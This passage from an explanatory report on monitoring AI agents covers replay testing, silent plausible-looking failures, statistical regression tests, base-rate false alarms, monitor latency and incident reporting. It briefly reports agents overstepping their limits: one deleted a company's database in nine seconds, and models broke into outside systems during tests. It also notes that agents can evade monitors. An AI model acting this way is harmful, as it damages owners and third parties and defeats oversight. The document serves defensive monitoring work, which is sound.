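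Recording takes little time. Chawla and Koul (2026) measured 23 microseconds per recorded step in *Chronicle*, a system for recording and replaying agent runs. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a full context contains names, addresses and complaints, and the log becomes one more database that can leak. *Chronicle* removes sensitive values before it stores anything, but this can also remove evidence. If the software replaces the email addresses of two people named Anna Berg with the same placeholder, nobody can tell from the log that the addresses differed. Using a separate placeholder for each address would preserve the difference.

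### Replaying a recording and running the agent again

In a replay, the software feeds the recorded outputs back into the program instead of calling the model and the tools, so it generates no tokens and sends no money. *AgentReplay* (2026), which uses recordings to compare the speed of model servers, follows the recorded actions for this reason rather than letting the agent choose again. A full replay shows what happened and lets engineers test the ordinary code around the model, but it can't show whether the model would make the same choice next time.

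Chawla and Koul add a variant called cut-point replay, in which some steps come from the recording and others run with new code. In one of their test cases, a refund tool used the order number as the amount, so order 5512 would get a refund of $5,512. Suppose the engineers add a $500 cap. To test it, they replay the model's recorded request and run the new payment code on it with a dummy account. The test fails with the old code and passes with the cap. If they replayed the recorded payment as well, the test would fail with or without the cap, because the payment code would never run.

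To see what such tests miss, the researchers made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The tests caught every alteration that let the recorded action through again. But each recording contains only one input, so the tests missed the 110 alterations that made no difference on that input. For example, if someone raised the cap to $5,000 by mistake, the code would still block $5,512 and the test would pass. The evidence is also limited to six three-step incidents that the researchers built themselves, with simulated model outputs.

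Running the agent again from a saved point instead shows how often the error occurs from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses such reruns to find the step that caused a failure. It keeps everything before a given step, has the model choose that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. After many repetitions for each step, the results for Anna Berg might look like this.

| Step that the model chooses again | Wrong refunds in 100 new runs |
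|---|---|
| 1. Search for the name | 48 |
| 2. Open one of the two records | 50 |
| 3. Propose the refund | 100 |
| 4. Write to the customer | 100 |

The money left at step 3, but by then the error was certain. Step 2 was the last point when a new choice could still prevent it. Step 1 also appears to matter, but only because every run restarted there repeats step 2. Shah's rule therefore picks the last step with a clear effect.

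Having another model read the log and identify the faulty step takes less computation, but the best accuracy Shah cites for this is about 14 percent, on a benchmark called Who&When. Shah tested the new rerun method only on artificial cases with known answers. The method requires the original model version and simulated tools, since the reruns from steps 1 to 3 would otherwise issue 300 real refunds to investigate one. With that version and a simulated account, reruns could show how often the PocketOS agent would delete the volume.

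### Errors that become plausible output

Engineers will look at a run's record only if something makes them suspect the run. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a draft paper from June, describes 22 incidents that initially raised no suspicion. They occurred within eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner messages and digests. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, but the automated indicators stayed green during each failure.

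Wu calls the most dangerous pattern "fail-plausible". An internal error doesn't stop the system or produce an alarm but turns into fluent, false output. One incident went as follows:

1. A nightly job sent the owner's notes to a model for summarizing. A malformed character made a request invalid, and the server returned an error message.
2. A bug stored the error messages in the place meant for summaries.
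3. A second call asked a model to find themes in the summaries. It produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that didn't exist. (The real attack on Hugging Face came later, in July.)
4. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a normal digest.

The most important repair was to send error messages through a separate channel so that they could no longer get mixed in with the data. An error could also be mistaken for data at the refund desk. If the order database returns an error page as ordinary text, the support agent may tell a customer that the company has no record of her order and reject her claim. A health check that tests only whether the agent replied within ten seconds would not detect the problem.

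Wu groups the 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone left out a step, or a diagnostic tool didn't work | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |
| Software hid the error or its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places for five days |
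| The error became plausible output | 4 | The invented crisis |
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 | An unusual character stopped a monitoring script for a week |

Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also mentions a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the agent had saved its notes in a file that the surrounding software treated as instructions. The agent then answered every message with a code word, which the software removed before delivery, so the owner received nothing. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked both the backups and the tools for investigating them. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

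The owner discovered about 70 percent of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Tests found almost none, mostly because Wu selected silent failures, which exclude any that a test caught immediately. This selection also largely explains why the system's automated audit could have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audit would block 13 of them from recurring.

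The study covers one system on one computer with one attentive owner, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had also helped build the system and drafted the paper. In one of the four "plausible" cases, an ordinary script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded a success, so no model invented anything. Failures still unnoticed when the study ended are missing from it, so the longest silence may well have exceeded 60 days. The incidents are good evidence that errors can take this form, but not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

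The refund company should have people read some of the output even when every indicator is green. Suppose its agents pay one wrong refund an hour, which no rate limit or circuit breaker would catch. That is 24 wrong refunds among 10,000 a day. An employee who compares 50 random refunds a day with the courier's records has an 11 percent chance each day of finding a wrong one, and will take about nine days on average to find the first. By then the company has lost roughly $8,500. Checking 200 refunds a day reduces the average to less than three days and the loss to about $2,500. The employee has to look at the original evidence, because the agent's summary will probably sound right.

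Monitors can fail silently as well. In Wu's system, 67 checks had run no code for months and reported success each time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something and seeing a check still pass. The refund company can test its monitors the same way, by planting a known wrong refund in a test account and confirming that it triggers an alarm. The alarm should also be sent through a channel that doesn't depend on the monitored system, or an outage in that system will stop the alarm too.

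### Testing for change when outputs vary

A single run, whether it succeeds or fails, can't show whether an update has made an agent worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much the results of even a large test can vary. The study ran coding agents with three open-weight models on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each set-up, or 60,000 runs in all. The success rates of the best and worst of ten identical tests differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which several set-ups reached, two tests of an unchanged agent will differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

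Engineers therefore have to compare success rates over many runs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for the number of runs each version needs:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_old − p_new)²

The first constant limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the second gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real decline. For a fall from 95 to 90 percent,

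n = 6.18 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 340

The company would need to run each version 340 times and could expect about 17 failures from the old one and 34 from the new one. The number of runs needed depends strongly on the size of the decline.

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 60 |
| 85% | about 110 |
| 90% | about 340 |
| 94% | about 6,400 |

These numbers are larger than some current guides recommend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs per task and a pass mark of 80 percent for a task that should succeed 90 percent of the time. With 20 runs, an agent whose success rate has fallen to 80 percent would still pass 63 percent of the time. For safety-critical tasks, the guide requires every run to succeed, but by the rule of three, 50 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent.

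Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests that are too small to decide. Suppose the company requires a success rate of 85 percent and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 79 to 96 percent, which includes 85 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the agent succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the lower limit is just above 85 percent, so the agent passes.

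Long agent runs can be expensive. At the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj assumes for a complex run, comparing two versions 340 times each costs $3,400 to $10,200. Sequential testing reduces this by checking the evidence after every run and stopping as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. To detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent with a 90 percent chance of success, a test of fixed size needs about 100 runs, and a sequential one averages about 54. (The paper gives an average of only 34 when the agent has become worse, but its own formula gives 54.)

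Engineers can also compare the agents' actions, for instance with the measures of action order that Rabanser and colleagues use. This can reveal a change in behavior before the success rate changes. But different actions aren't necessarily worse, so someone still has to judge whether the difference matters.

One reason to release an update in stages is that test claims never match live ones exactly. The company should keep the old version running and assign claims to the two versions at random. If it compared this week's results with last week's instead, a storm that delayed thousands of parcels could make a good update look bad. When thousands of graded runs of the old version are available, about 150 graded runs of the new one are enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 95 to 90 percent. At 100 runs a day, that takes a day and a half.

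A still more cautious step is to let the new version only propose actions on live claims while the old version continues to handle them. Engineers can then compare the proposals with the old version's actions without exposing customers to the new version's mistakes. This works well for the first action in a run, but later actions are harder to compare because the new version doesn't receive the results its own actions would have produced.

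### Why most alarms are false

Random samples and regression tests find frequent errors. To find rare, serious ones, the company needs a detector that examines every action, but when harmful actions are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose ten of a million actions are harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9 percent of its alarms are true. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours.

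*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem for computer networks. If intruders cause 20 of a million log entries a day, a detector that catches all 20 but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would be right in only about 2 percent of its alarms. Axelsson expected security staff to stop paying attention long before the share of real alarms fell that low. If the people who check the refund company's alarms did as badly as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, they would recognize about one of the nine harmful actions.

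A lower false-alarm rate helps far more than a higher detection rate.

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would add only one true alarm. Engineers can usually lower the false-alarm rate by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more failures.

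**Severity tiers** avoid part of this trade-off. Suppose deletions, emails to outsiders and large refunds make up 1 percent of all actions but include eight of the ten harmful ones. If only alarms about these actions go straight to a person, that person sees about seven true alarms and ten false ones. The ratio improves with the same detector because harmful actions are 80 times as common in this tier as among all actions. The other 990 or so false alarms and about two true ones can go into a list from which someone checks a sample each week. The company will find those two late or never, which is reasonable only if actions in the lower tier do little damage.

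**Combined signals** can help even more. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, an alarm that goes off only when both detectors flag an action will catch eight of the ten harmful actions and raise only about one false alarm. But if the second detector also flags a tenth of the harmless actions that the first wrongly flagged, there are 100 false alarms. Two models that read the same text may well make the same mistakes. A better pair is a model that reads the agent's output and a program that compares the refund with the courier's records.

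### Stopping in time

An alarm limits damage only if someone or something stops the agent before the damage is complete. OpenAI runs a monitor on its internal coding agents that assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerts the responsible team, according to IT Brief Australia. The monitor reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If a refund agent pays ten wrong $40 refunds a minute, a delay of 30 minutes costs $12,000 and a delay of one minute costs $400. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. To prevent an action that fast, a monitor has to check it before execution, or the system has to delay the action for longer than the monitor takes. A ten-minute hold on emails, for example, is too short if the review can take 30 minutes.

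Responding to an alarm also takes time. If an alarm arrives at 3 a.m. and only a manager may stop the agents, the damage continues until she wakes up. The company can let severe alarms stop the agents automatically and have a person decide when to restart them. When only nine of a thousand alarms are real, automatic stops would halt the refund desk all day, so this works only for the tier where most alarms are real. Agents can also evade monitors, so the absence of alarms doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

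### Reporting incidents to other organizations

Some failures are hard for any single company to detect. Suppose a flaw in a rented model causes one wrong payment in 100,000 runs. A company with 1,000 runs a day would see it about once in 100 days and might blame bad luck. If 200 such companies reported their cases to one place, it would receive about two reports a day. The organization that suffers the damage may not notice either. When Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, the affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed.

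A useful incident report needs much of what a run record contains. Wu discusses a 2025 proposal by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for what reports on agent incidents should include. Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, because other companies can use those two facts to see what their own monitoring may miss. A company may hesitate to publish them, since they are the most embarrassing part of the report.

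Legal duties to report incidents fall mainly on the developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A morning of wrongly refused refunds would probably meet neither law's definition. Both laws also require reports only to public authorities, not to other companies that use the model. If a refund company wants to hear about a faulty update on the day its provider discovers it, its contract should therefore require same-day notice.
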